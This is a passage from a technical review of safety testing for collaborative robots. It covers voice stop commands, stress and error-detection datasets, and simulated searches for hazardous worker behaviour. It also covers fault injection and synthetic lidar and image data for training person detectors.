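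Augmentation could also make a calm recording of "stop" sound roughly like an alarmed shout. Tuttösí and colleagues mention work on Telugu speech recognition in which researchers changed the pitch, energy and speed of recordings to make them resemble emotional speech. The same changes could be applied to stop commands, but only a test on real shouts would show whether the imitation is good enough.

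### Voices and faces as evidence of trouble

For *MultiPhysio-HRC*, a study of stress, Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues (2025) recorded the voices, faces, heart activity, breathing and brain signals of native Italian speakers. On the first day, participants did timed mental tests with a ticking clock and walked along a plank above a virtual street. On the second, they took apart e-bike batteries, first by hand and then with a Fanuc cobot that they directed by voice. The researchers had replaced the battery cells with aluminium cylinders, which removed the most obvious hazard.

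Other researchers study reactions to a robot's mistakes. ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in detecting robot errors from people's behaviour. The *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) used sessions with a robotic well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with a social robot and a voice assistant, and *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam videos of people watching clips of failures. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a robotic crash cart (a hospital trolley of emergency supplies) made deliberate communication errors while people looked for items.

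| Dataset | People | Amount | Source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPhysio-HRC | 55, of whom 42 came on the robot day | total hours not stated | timed tests, virtual heights, repeated work |
| ERR@HRI 2024 | 23 | 89 sessions | mistakes by a robotic coach |
| ERR@HRI 2.0 | 42 | 101 sessions, 15.8 hours | interruptions and misunderstandings |
| ERR@HRI 3.0 | 45 and 29, in two datasets | 7.1 hours and 31 minutes | failures on a screen |
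| RFM-HRI | 41 | 214 trials | planned communication errors |

None of these datasets involves a real physical hazard from a robot, but their results so far show that a voice or a face reveals little.

Bussolan and colleagues trained programs to sort people's stress into low, medium and high. With voice alone, the F1 score was 0.34 to 0.36 for stress and 0.37 to 0.41 for mental workload. Guessing among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. They conclude that voice was the least informative signal, which is true of their attempts to predict exact questionnaire scores. None of the signals worked well, but in the three-class test voice did at least as well as the heart, skin, muscle and breathing sensors.

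The labels also limit what a detector can learn. Participants filled in the questionnaires after each task, so each label covers minutes of work, whereas a safety monitor would have to identify the second in which the voice changed.

The labels in ERR@HRI 2.0 are more precise. Two people watched the recordings and marked the start and end of 414 robot errors, such as interrupting the user, and 224 moments when the user tried to correct the robot. A baseline program used facial movements, head position, sound and transcripts. It detected 39.5% of the robot errors in the test sessions, with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the attempted corrections, with 97 false alarms. If the 20 test sessions were of average length, they lasted about 3.1 hours, so the program raised a false alarm about robot errors nearly once a minute. A cobot that stopped anywhere near that often would get little work done.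 Two teams beat the baseline results.

Cao and colleagues released only measurements extracted from the recordings, such as loudness and pitch, to protect the participants' privacy, so nobody can listen to the original sound for gasps. Parreira and colleagues released raw video to teams that signed a data agreement. Their baseline programs still did little better than guessing. Their accuracy, averaged over the two possible answers, was 50.4% for judging whether someone was watching a failure and 57.2% for judging whether someone expected a bad outcome. Three teams submitted better models.

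In the crash-cart trials, Batra and colleagues found that people became less confused and more frustrated as the errors continued, so a detector trained on first reactions could miss later ones. They also cite research suggesting that hesitation and changes in speaking rate can reveal trouble before anyone complains, which would be valuable next to a moving arm. However, their robot guided people with sounds and lights, and its errors were failures of communication.

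### Screams recorded somewhere else

Researchers building scream detectors have mostly taken their recordings from the internet. *Real-Time Scream Detection and Position Estimation for Worker Safety in Construction Sites* (2024) combines two public collections into 6,621 files, of which 2,445 are screams. *DroneAudioset* (2025), made for search and rescue, takes its screams and cries from existing sources such as Freesound, a sound-sharing website.

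These files are useful for teaching a program what a scream sounds like, but more than a third of the construction files are screams, a far higher share than on a real building site. People also shout for harmless reasons, and a worker calling a colleague over the noise of a machine might sound just as alarming. When Tuttösí and colleagues tried an existing emotion recogniser on four of the emotions in BERSt, it labelled most clips as anger, and it did much worse on neutral phrases when the actors shouted them.

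We found no dataset that pairs alarmed speech with contact from a robot. Batra and colleagues compare 15 datasets on emotions, errors and human–robot interaction, and list none as having both sound and touch. Staged collisions could supply impact sounds and perhaps a surprised "ow". Real fear is harder to record, because the person would have to believe the robot was about to injure them.

### Why a shout cannot replace the button

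A rated emergency stop is one that its manufacturer has shown, using functional safety methods, to fail rarely enough for its purpose. Control.com's *Researchers Develop Voice Control for Machining Equipment* notes that stop buttons must be within arm's reach of every hazard, and suggests that yelling "help!" could also shut down a machine. Voice shutdown would be a good addition to stop buttons, but using it to replace them would require much stronger evidence than anyone has published for the recognisers above.

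To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser misses fewer than one shouted "stop" in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 shouts without a miss (the rule of three). If its real clips are spread evenly across commands, MIVIA-ISC has roughly 155 human recordings of each, spoken into phones. The 3,000 shouts would also have to cover the accents, distances and noises of the actual workplace.

More parts can also fail, because one program has to detect that someone is speaking before another can work out the words. In *SigmaCollab* (2025), which recorded people doing physical tasks with an AI assistant, a small version of Whisper had a word error rate of 20.2% in live use. The speech detector's errors amounted to 12.4% of the speaking time. A loud machine could make both programs fail at once, perhaps just when it is doing something dangerous.

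Delay is another problem. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* reports an average of 0.8 seconds between a command and the wheelchair's response. In the earlier example, a robot and a person approach each other at 1 and 1.6 metres a second, so the gap between them would shrink by 2.1 metres in that time. Shouting may sometimes be quicker than reaching for a button, but a person in danger may be unable to shout. For example, the die-cast operator whom a robot pinned by the chest in 1984 may not have had enough breath.

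A voice channel can still help if its mistakes are harmless. A false "stop" delays work by a few seconds, so the robot can halt for any loud word that might be "stop". It should never restart on a spoken command, because "start" and "stop" begin with the same two consonants.

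## Searching a simulator for dangerous worker behaviour

A staged collision can only show an accident somebody thought of beforehand. Real accidents also happen because a worker does something the cell's planners didn't expect, such as skipping a step or reaching around a fence. A physics simulator can run thousands of such mistakes without hurting anyone, but somebody still has to decide what the simulated worker does in each run.

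Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, treated the choice of which worker behaviours to simulate as a search problem. They defined everything a worker might do in a small production cell, then used a danger score to guide the choice. The robots in their model always respond the same way to the same behaviour, so only the worker's actions determine whether a run ends in an accident.

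### A worker with four actions

In their example, a worker brings parts to a robot arm, which machines them and loads them onto a mobile robot. While the mobile robot takes a finished part away, the worker walks to a storage station, picks up a new part and waits for the mobile robot to pass. The worker then walks back, puts the part down in front of the arm and waits again. The arm starts work when a sensor mat detects that the worker has returned.

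The simulated worker can walk to the other station ($t$), pick up a part ($p$), wait ($w$) or put a part down ($d$). The intended sequence is $(t, p, w, t, d, w)$. With four choices at each of six steps, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences. Huck and colleagues also varied the walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the part lands. With only five values for each of these three parameters, there would be 512,000 behaviours to simulate.

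Most of the sequences are impossible. For example, a worker can't put down a part without having picked one up. Huck and colleagues described the workflow as a finite state machine, which lists the situations that can arise and the actions that are possible in each. Here a situation consists of the locations of the worker and the part. A program rejected every sequence that included an impossible action, which left 266, or about 6.5% of the total. The remaining sequences still include foolish behaviour, such as walking back without waiting for the mobile robot.

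If there isn't enough time to simulate all 266, the program starts with the sequences closest to the intended one. Huck and colleagues count four basic errors: inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two neighbouring actions. The error distance $d_e$ is the smallest number of basic errors that turns the intended sequence into the one in question. (Spelling checkers use a similar measure to compare words.)

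In the sequence $(t, p, w, t, w, d)$, the worker waits before putting the part down instead of afterwards, so the error distance is 1. In $(t, w, w, p, w, w)$, the worker waits at the storage station, picks up the part late and never brings it back. This takes three substitutions, so the error distance is 3.

Starting with small distances makes sense if workers usually make one or two mistakes in a cycle and rarely make four. But the measure counts all errors equally, though some are surely more common. Impatient workers, for example, probably skip the wait far more often than they forget to pick up the part.

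### Scoring the danger

The program calculates a risk score $r$ at every moment of a run. Let $v_R$ be the robot's speed, $d_{HR}$ its distance from the worker, $F_c$ the estimated force of a collision and $F_{\max}$ the force limit for the body part concerned. Then

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_R < v_{\text{crit}} \\ e^{-d_{HR}} & \text{if } v_R \ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d_{HR} > 0 \\ \dfrac{F_c}{F_{\max}} + 1 & \text{if } v_R \ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d_{HR} = 0 \end{cases}$$

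The first case covers a robot moving slower than the critical speed $v_{\text{crit}}$, too slow to do much harm. The user chooses this speed, typically 0.25 metres a second. The second case covers a fast robot that isn't touching the worker. The score is 0.37 at a distance of one metre and 0.82 at 20 centimetres. The third case covers contact with a fast robot, and the added 1 makes any such contact score higher than any near miss.

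A run's score is the highest value reached during it. Huck and colleagues called a behaviour hazardous if it scored above 1.7, which means a collision at more than 70% of the force limit. The limit for a blow to the back of the hand is 280 newtons, so a behaviour that led to a blow there above 196 newtons would count as hazardous.

The first case has a serious weakness. Every collision in CHICO would score zero, because its arm never reached the typical critical speed. That seems fair for light bumps, but a slow arm can also trap a hand against a bench and press increasingly hard. A user worried about trapping would have to lower the critical speed or add a separate rule.

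The score also has no term for attention, whereas Katranis and colleagues gave the most weight to the direction of the worker's head. The omission matters less here because a search can test the things a distracted worker might do, without having to predict what the worker will do next, as a live monitor must.

### Exploring, then optimising

The search has a fixed number of simulation runs, divided between two phases. In the exploration phase, the program simulates each sequence once, in order of error distance, with the normal walking speed and place for the part. In the optimisation phase, it changes the speed and the coordinates in the sequences that scored highest without crossing the threshold, to raise their scores.

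For this second phase, Huck and colleagues used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the scores and no formula for how they depend on the parameters. With three parameters, the method compares four points at a time and repeatedly replaces the worst. Huck and colleagues allowed at most eight runs per sequence, and scoring the starting points probably took about half of those, so the optimisation was fairly crude.

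They compared this guided search with a random search that picked sequences and parameters without using the error distance or the risk score. They tested each search ten times with 500 runs and ten times with 300.

| Runs | Search | Hazardous behaviours found, average | Lowest and highest | Average error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | guided | 34 | 30 to 38 | 3.2 |
| 500 | random | 26.7 | 24 to 29 | 3.1 |
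| 300 | guided | 16.9 | 14 to 19 | 2.6 |
| 300 | random | 17.2 | 9 to 24 | 3.0 |

With 500 runs, the worst guided search found more hazardous behaviours than the best random one. With 300 runs the advantage disappeared, probably because of how Huck and colleagues divided the budget. They reserved 60% of the runs for exploration. In a 500-run search, this is enough to try all 266 sequences and leaves 234 runs to optimise at least 29 of them at eight runs each. In a 300-run search, it covers only 180 sequences and leaves enough runs to optimise about 15. The smaller guided search therefore never tried the 86 sequences furthest from the intended one, while the random search could still pick them.

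The guided search with 300 runs did find hazards closer to the intended sequence. An engineer may well prefer these, since a hazard that requires a single mistake is more pressing than one that requires three mistakes in six steps.

Small changes to the method matter a good deal. In another version, the program chose sequences for optimisation at random, with higher odds for those with higher scores. It found only 23.7 hazardous behaviours with 500 runs and 11.9 with 300, fewer than the purely random search, because it used too many runs on sequences unlikely to cause a collision.

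The random search also drew from the 266 sequences that the workflow rules allow, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of those rules. The rules may well have helped more than the risk score did, because they removed over nine tenths of the sequences before the first simulation.

Huck and colleagues deliberately built flaws into the cell so that both the arm and the mobile robot could hit a worker who strayed from the routine. So many of the 34 hazardous behaviours are probably variations on the same few collisions rather than separate hazards.

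It is also unclear how many hazardous behaviours the search missed. Huck and colleagues didn't simulate every behaviour to compare, because it would have taken too much computing time. In a later study, they completed 500 runs in about half an hour. At that speed, running all 266 sequences with five values for each parameter would take about 33 hours. That is too slow for everyday use, but well worth doing once for a small example like this.

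### Leaning around the fence

The worker in this example can be early, late or in a hurry, but can't take an unusual path. The team had already tried searches that control the worker's movements more directly. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) placed a virtual worker in a cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. Every 0.2 seconds, a search program chose one of 30 combinations of walking, turning and bending. They planted one flaw at a time, such as a missing piece of fence, and gave the program 200 attempts to make the worker touch the moving robot.

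The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the actions tried so far and how dangerous they turned out to be. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, give the rule for returning to an action that the program has already tried in situation $s$. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

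$Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and the reward is higher for more dangerous runs. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program chose that action there. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, so it doesn't stop testing them too soon. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

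In the 2020 cell, random search found the planted flaw in 14 of 30 tests, while two versions of tree search found it in 28 and 29. For the 2021 study, people outside the project designed six workplaces with one flaw each, which makes it less likely that the hazards happened to suit the method. Tree search found the flaw in 59 of 60 tests and random search in 53.

Some of the planted flaws would be easy to overlook on a drawing. In one workplace, a sensor mat stops the robot when someone steps in front of the cell, but the mat is too narrow, so a worker can walk around it and reach behind the fence. In another, the robot slows down enough outside its cell to make a collision harmless, but only while its gripper is empty. Once it picks up a heavy workpiece, a collision at the same speed exceeds the force limit.

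The program's one miss was in the workplace with the narrow mat. It found a collision whose force was below the limit and kept trying variations of it, without finding the harder collision nearby.

These searches cover only 1.6 seconds (eight actions of 0.2 seconds each), in which the virtual worker can walk about 2.6 metres. The user therefore has to place the worker fairly close to the hazard, which requires some idea of where the hazard might be. The workflow search covers a whole production cycle, but with a much cruder model of the worker.

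A person also has to replay each collision and decide whether it could really happen. The 2021 program calculated the force from the robot's speed but not its direction, so it could flag contact with an arm moving away from the worker.

### Why finding nothing proves little

One simulated collision can expose a flaw, but finding none doesn't prove that the robot system is safe, because a different search or worker model might find one. Huck and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in all three papers and recommend using simulation alongside other forms of hazard analysis.

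Most of the deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance, but the simulated worker can only walk, wait, pick up and put down, so the search would leave out tasks such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. The risk score also assumes exactly one worker, so the search couldn't produce an accident in which a coworker restarts the robot while someone is inside its enclosure. Engineers could add these actions and a second worker to the model, but only if they thought of them, and the number of sequences would grow quickly. With eight actions instead of four, there would be 262,144 sequences of six steps.

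Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, measured how much a simplified model can miss. They first described a workplace as a set of events without durations, such as "the worker enters the area" and "the robot stops". A program then found sequences that could put the worker and a running robot in the same area. Finally, they simulated these sequences in detail with realistic timing, which is needed to show whether the robot would stop before the worker arrived.

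This combination found more dangerous sequences than searching the simulator directly. But in the more complex of the two workplaces, the simple model and the simulator often gave different results. Forty-four sequences were dangerous in both. Another 39 were dangerous only in the simple model, mostly because it divided the workspace into large areas. Eleven were dangerous only in the simulator, so the simple model missed a fifth of the 55 that were dangerous there. In some of these 11, the worker was bending over the workpiece and pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The simple model didn't describe the worker's body in enough detail for this to happen.

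Huck and colleagues warn that a simulator can differ from the real workplace in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured that second gap for a cobot cell. It could be smaller than the first, because the simulator includes shapes and timing, but the simulated worker is still much simpler than a person.

None of these searches estimates how often accidents happen. The 2020 program was based on adaptive stress testing, which researchers had used on aircraft collision avoidance. That method rewards likely actions as well as dangerous ones. Huck and colleagues removed the reward for likelihood because they wanted to find hazards however improbable. This is sensible for finding design flaws, but it means the share of runs ending in a collision can't serve as an accident rate.

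### Making the robot fail instead

The robots in these searches always work as designed, and only the worker behaves unexpectedly. In fault injection, by contrast, engineers deliberately corrupt a signal or a command and record what the robot does.

Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated a Franka arm drilling and welding at a bench, with two human hands at random places beside the workpiece. In each trial they corrupted the reading of one joint's position sensor by adding either a constant error, called a bias, or random noise. They varied the joint, the size of the error, and when it started and ended. Their program measured the distance from the tool to the centre of each hand and recorded a safety violation whenever either distance was less than 20 centimetres.

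A bias is dangerous because the robot corrects an error that doesn't exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base joint reads 0.2 radians too high and the tool is 0.6 metres from it. The controller turns the joint back by 0.2 radians, and the tool ends up about 12 centimetres from where it should be. In the simulator, such corrections often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly.

Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials of each task, half with bias and half with noise. The trials with bias produced 1,402 violations in welding and 1,092 in drilling. The trials with noise produced none, because the path planner usually couldn't find a path until the noise stopped, and the robot paused or skipped a step instead. A planner that smoothed the noise and kept the robot moving might produce a different result.

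Each violation is a single sample in a recording, so one slow approach can produce hundreds. Violations make up 1.3% of the samples from welding with bias and 1.1% of those from drilling. Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 trials with bias contained a violation, which would be more useful for a safety assessment. The distance rule also covers only the tool, so the robot's elbow could hit someone without being counted as a violation.

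The published recordings could still be useful for training a fault detector. In one example, a bias in one joint's sensor at first changes only that joint's movement. Two other joints move unusually only after the arm has hit something, so a detector that required unusual movement in several joints would not detect the fault until after the collision.

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robots controlled by neural networks that turn camera images into arm movements. They used eight kinds of fault, including hiding an object from the camera, swapping two objects in a written instruction, reducing friction and delaying one arm. For each faulty run, they also ran a control in which the fault had no effect. This helps to separate violations caused by the fault from those the robot would have committed anyway.

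Of 1,600 faulty runs, 699 broke a safety rule, including all 200 in which the timing of a handover between the robot's two arms was disturbed. In a further comparison, 82 runs completed the task despite a violation, so checking only for task completion would have counted them as successes. However, the tasks involve no people, so the results concern dropped objects and clumsy contact more than injuries.

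Neither fault injection nor behaviour search would produce an accident in which a sensor fails just as a worker reaches in, because the hands in the drilling and welding trials never move and the robots in Huck's cells never malfunction. A search could include the fault as one more parameter, but it would need many more runs.

### Working from a list of hazards

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a third approach, which has five steps. Engineers first write a list of everything that needs protection, from a worker's arm to the company's reputation, and then list the ways each item is vulnerable. They turn each vulnerability into a specific chain of events, such as an obstructed sensor that fails to detect a person. A simulator produces thousands of labelled variations of each chain, and the engineers use these to fine-tune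 an AI model. The proposal comes from a company, SafePi.ai, and includes no experiment.

Its example is a humanoid robot that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten, where a local rule requires objects to be at least 10 centimetres from the edge. A child running past could bump the table and knock the can off. The simulator varies the table, the can and the lighting, and labels each scene safe if the can is more than 10 centimetres from the edge and a violation if it is closer.

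The labels therefore depend on the rule and not on whether a child would get hurt. A can at 11 centimetres counts as safe even if a hard bump would knock it down. A model trained on these scenes could learn to find the edge of a table in a camera image, which is useful, but it would learn nothing about children. Checking the rule would require simulating the bump at a range of speeds and child weights.

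A list can include hazards that a search over worker behaviour would never reach, such as a battery that overheats. It also lets an auditor check each synthetic scene against a written hazard. But it can only contain hazards that somebody thought of. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also want to cover harm that emerges when many robots interact, such as a deadlock between warehouse robots that each work correctly. They don't explain how a list of causes and effects would reveal such harm in advance.

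Engineers could use a list to decide which actions and faults to include in a search, then add what the search finds to the list.

### Simulated people since 2025

Researchers have since made simulated people more varied. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked with the robot maker PAL Robotics to test a mobile robot in simulated buildings. They used a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. They gave the VLM a labelled map, the robot's route and a safety requirement, such as keeping a certain distance from people. The VLM then wrote a scene in which people doing ordinary jobs, such as sorting packages, would get in the robot's way.

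After each simulation, the VLM used the positions of everyone involved and the smallest distance between the robot and people to write a harder scene. This resembles Huck's search, but uses the VLM's general knowledge instead of the workflow rules and the error distance. The scenes made the robot's behaviour more variable than a baseline method did.

The VLM chose only the people's tasks and the points they passed through, while another program, HuNavSim, controlled how they walked. HuNavSim relies partly on a social force model, in which people move as if their destination attracted them and obstacles pushed them away. This produces believable crowds, but a simulated person who automatically steers around obstacles is a poor model of someone who hasn't noticed the robot.

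For robot arms, *HARP-Bench* (2026) uses recorded human movements, many of them by professional actors, to animate people around a working robot. It reports the share of runs with a collision, the average minimum distance, and the share of time the robot spends within 10 centimetres of a person. The movements look natural but follow a script, so the simulated people don't adapt to the robot as real ones would.

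*HRIBench* (2026) generates movements from written descriptions, with more than 50 variations for each task. In some scenarios an intruder disturbs the work, on the same schedule for every robot program. This fixed schedule makes comparisons between programs fair, but it is likely to find fewer weaknesses than a search that adapts to the robot it is testing.

A hazard search would benefit from varying workers' bodies as well as their movements, because a fence that stops an average worker's arm may not stop a longer one. *GenPHRI* (2026) uses AI agents to build scenes in which a robot touches a person, and tries each scene with 100 different human bodies, though it mainly measures whether the robot can reach the right places and follow its path safely.

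### From the simulator to a real robot

None of these projects reports a simulated collision with a worker that later occurred or was reproduced in a real cell. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. They searched for situations where a person and a robot arm work badly together, for example when the person labels packages while the robot stamps them. They then recreated four simulated failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

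The two failures that Bhatt and colleagues describe in most detail are delays, not collisions. In one, the robot guessed wrongly which package the person would reach for next, started towards the same one, and had to go all the way back to another. In the other, it guessed correctly but came close to the limits of its joints and had to plan a new path. The tests show that these failures can occur outside the simulator if somebody moves in a certain way, but not that people would move that way on their own, and the researchers don't claim that they would.

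Their search method also deals with the problem of finding the same hazard many times. It sorts scenarios into a grid according to features such as the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting, and keeps only the worst failure in each cell of the grid. If $f(\theta_i)$ measures how badly the scenario in cell $i$ went, the program tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)$$

over all $M$ cells, with zero for an empty one. Fifty versions of one failure in the same cell therefore count only once. A search for collisions could use the body part and the type of contact as its features, which would probably give an engineer a more useful list than 34 variations on a few planted flaws.

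The search also exposed errors in the simulator. The simulated arm could not reach some places that the real arm could, because the file describing the robot contained small mistakes. Such mistakes could cause a hazard search to miss a collision.

There is some evidence from industry that simulated failures can be realistic. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers tried a tool that searches for obstacle layouts in which a mobile robot from the company ANYbotics fails. They said that the failures matched those of real robots, and one had never seen a failure that the tool hadn't already produced. This is the opinion of a group of users, however, and the obstacles didn't walk, reach or lean as workers do.

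Engineers could check collisions in a similar way without endangering anyone. The simulator records where the worker's hand is and what the robot is doing at the moment of impact. Engineers could put a force-measuring device in that place, trigger the sensors as the simulated worker did, and run the real robot. Repeating this for the ten or twenty worst runs would show how many of the collisions also happen with the real robot, and how close the estimated forces are to the measured ones.

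## Training detectors on synthetic people and scenes

A simulated accident can expose a flaw in a work cell, and it can also serve as a training example. A detector that finds people near a robot needs thousands of labelled recordings. Labelling real recordings by hand is slow, but a simulator can label its output automatically because the scene file lists every object's position. The detector has to work on real recordings, so the test, as with synthetic voices, is whether adding the simulated examples improves its performance on them.

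### Virtual people in an empty room

*Raphael* (Licaret, Aalerud and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors trained at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, to find people and a robot arm in overhead lidar scans of a new room. The researchers had 2,652 labelled scans from three other places, none of which contained a robot. They scanned the new room while it was empty and added virtual people, rather than labelling scans of it.

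A lidar scan is a point cloud, a set of points where laser beams hit something. Licaret and colleagues took the median of each point across several scans of the empty room, then used a program to join the points into a mesh, a surface made of small connected faces. Another program found flat horizontal areas and classified the large ones as floor and those about 0.7 metres up as desks, which showed where a person could plausibly stand or sit.

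The people came from a pack of 22 animated figures with nine animations. For each scan, the program randomly chose the number, size, position and direction of the figures and froze each at a random moment of its animation. It also gave the virtual robot arm random joint angles and checked that the arm didn't pass through itself.

A virtual copy of the sensor then scanned the scene. The real sensor redirects its beams with eight mirrors, so the program traced each beam from its source to a mirror and on to the first surface it met. Each hit became a point, labeled by whether it was on a person, the robot or the room.

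These scans were too clean, because real lidar beams sometimes fail to return and measured distances are slightly wrong. Licaret and colleagues measured both effects on the real sensor and trained small neural networks to predict them from the distance $d$ and the angle $\varphi$ at which the beam meets the surface. The simulated distance was then

$$\tilde d = d + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \sigma(d,\varphi)^2\big)$$

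where $\varepsilon$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. (The real errors didn't quite follow this bell curve.) The program also deleted points where the edges of the mirrors regularly cause gaps.

Each virtual scan took 27.6 seconds to make, compared with 6.2 minutes to label a similar real one by hand. The 1,500 virtual scans therefore took about 11.5 hours of computing, while labeling as many real scans would have taken a person 155 hours.

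### Adapting the detector to real scans

Licaret and colleagues first trained a detector on the virtual scans and the labelled real scans from the other places. They then ran it on 1,200 unlabelled real scans of the new room and treated each detection with a confidence of at least 0.6 as a correct label, called a pseudo-label. Finally, they continued training on the pseudo-labelled scans and the labelled real scans, leaving out the virtual ones.

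This second stage can help because the pseudo-labelled scans contain the real sensor's noise and real people's postures. But it can also reinforce mistakes, including missed people, the worst kind of error for a safety system. If the first detector misses someone crouching behind the robot, that person gets no label, and the second stage trains the detector to treat the crouching shape as background.

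To score a detector, researchers compare the box it draws around a person with the correct box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume the two boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together. Here a detection counted as correct if its IoU was above 50%. Average precision (AP) then summarises the trade-off between false detections and missed people:

$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

$P(R)$ is the precision when the confidence threshold is low enough to give recall $R$. A perfect detector scores 100%.

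The test used 600 scans of the new room. The table gives the AP, in percent, of two detectors, DSVT and PointPillars.

| Training data | People, DSVT | People, PointPillars | Robot, DSVT | Robot, PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans from other places | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | – |
| The same, with real people pasted into the empty room | 71.3 | 74.2 | – | – |
| Real scans from other places and virtual scans | 81.0 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
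| After the second stage | 82.8 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 80.7 |

The improvement from almost zero overstates how much the virtual people helped. The sensor in the new room was about twice as high as in the other places, so the original detectors failed almost completely. Cutting people out of the old scans and pasting them into the empty room solved most of this problem without any virtual people. The virtual scans beat pasting by 9.7 points with DSVT, but only 1.6 with PointPillars.

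Even these gains are uncertain. All 600 test scans come from one five-minute recording of about five people, so many of the scans are nearly identical. Licaret and colleagues also had no separate validation data. They watched the test scores during training and reported the best stable ones, which probably makes all the reported scores somewhat too high.

The robot scores are in some ways more impressive, because the first-stage detectors had never trained on a real scan of a robot. Adding the simulated noise raised PointPillars' score only from 76.0% to 77.6%, so most of its success came from the shapes and the virtual sensor. However, a robot arm is easier to simulate than a person, since it is rigid and the manufacturer can supply its exact dimensions.

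### From 98.9% to 45%

Synthetic lidar data don't always transfer so well. In *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mohammadi Amin, Caldwell and van de Venn (2025) used the simulator Isaac Sim to make 300 point clouds of people, robots and driverless carts. They trained a network to label each point as one of seven classes, such as human, robot or floor. The network labelled 98.9% of points correctly in simulation but only 45% in real scans.

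This drop is a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance on synthetic data and in the real world. To close it, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues fine-tuned the network by training it further on 25 real scans. They changed only its last two layers so that it would keep what it had learned from the simulator. Its accuracy on 81 other real scans rose to about 97.8%.

A few real scans clearly helped a great deal. The contribution of the 300 synthetic scans is less clear, because Mohammadi Amin and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on the 25 real scans alone. That comparison is needed because the real scans might have been enough by themselves, since they came from similar laboratory scenes and much of each scan was walls, floor and furniture.

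Some of the synthetic scenes showed dangerous interactions, which was one of the reasons for using a simulator. But safety rules had kept the most hazardous situations out of the real recordings, so the 97.8% score comes from ordinary scenes. It doesn't show whether training on simulated dangers would help the network in a real dangerous situation.

### Varying what should not matter

A common way to reduce the gap is domain randomisation, which varies features of the synthetic scenes that the detector should ignore. If every simulated worker wears an orange vest, a detector could learn to look for orange and then miss a worker in a grey jacket. When the vest's colour changes at random from picture to picture, colour no longer helps, and the detector has to rely on something more dependable, such as the shape of the body.

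Researchers can vary the light, textures, poses, camera position and sensor noise in the same way. In mathematical terms, they look for the detector settings $w$ with the lowest average error over many random scenes:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\Big[L\big(f_w(x_\xi),\, y_\xi\big)\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the list of scene settings, drawn at random from chosen ranges $p$, and $x_\xi$ is the picture made with those settings. Its correct labels are $y_\xi$, the detector's output is $f_w(x_\xi)$, and $L$ measures the error. If the ranges are wide enough, the detector may treat a real factory as just another variation.

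The main alternative, described in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026), is to make each scene as realistic as possible. Licaret and colleagues combined the two methods by copying the room and the sensor closely but randomising the people and the robot's posture.

Some variations make a detector worse. Licaret and colleagues placed virtual people only on floors and desks, because allowing them to stand inside walls would make it harder for the detector to separate people from the background. Randomisation also covers only what somebody thought to vary. If all the virtual workers are upright, varying the lighting won't teach a detector to recognise a worker lying under a conveyor.

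A simple version of randomisation seems to have worked well in a human–robot work cell. *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) describes a detector trained on hands cut out of pictures with a white background and pasted onto 107 laboratory backgrounds in varying light. On 246 test images, its average F1 score for detecting whether a hand was present was 0.9996 out of a possible 1. This task is easier than locating a hand precisely or predicting where it will go.

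### Rendered and generated pictures of building sites

A synthetic picture can come from a 3D program, which calculates how light falls on modelled objects, or from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Benkedadra, Saoudi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using pictures of construction sites with workers, cranes and excavators. Finding workers among these machines is similar to finding people around robots, which the study doesn't cover.

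They used 3,000 labelled photographs and made 3,000 images with each method. For the rendered images, they built a virtual construction site in the game engine Unity and randomised features such as the lighting, materials and camera position. For the diffusion images, a program extracted the outlines from each photograph, and Stable Diffusion generated a new image that followed them. The new image kept the labels of the original.

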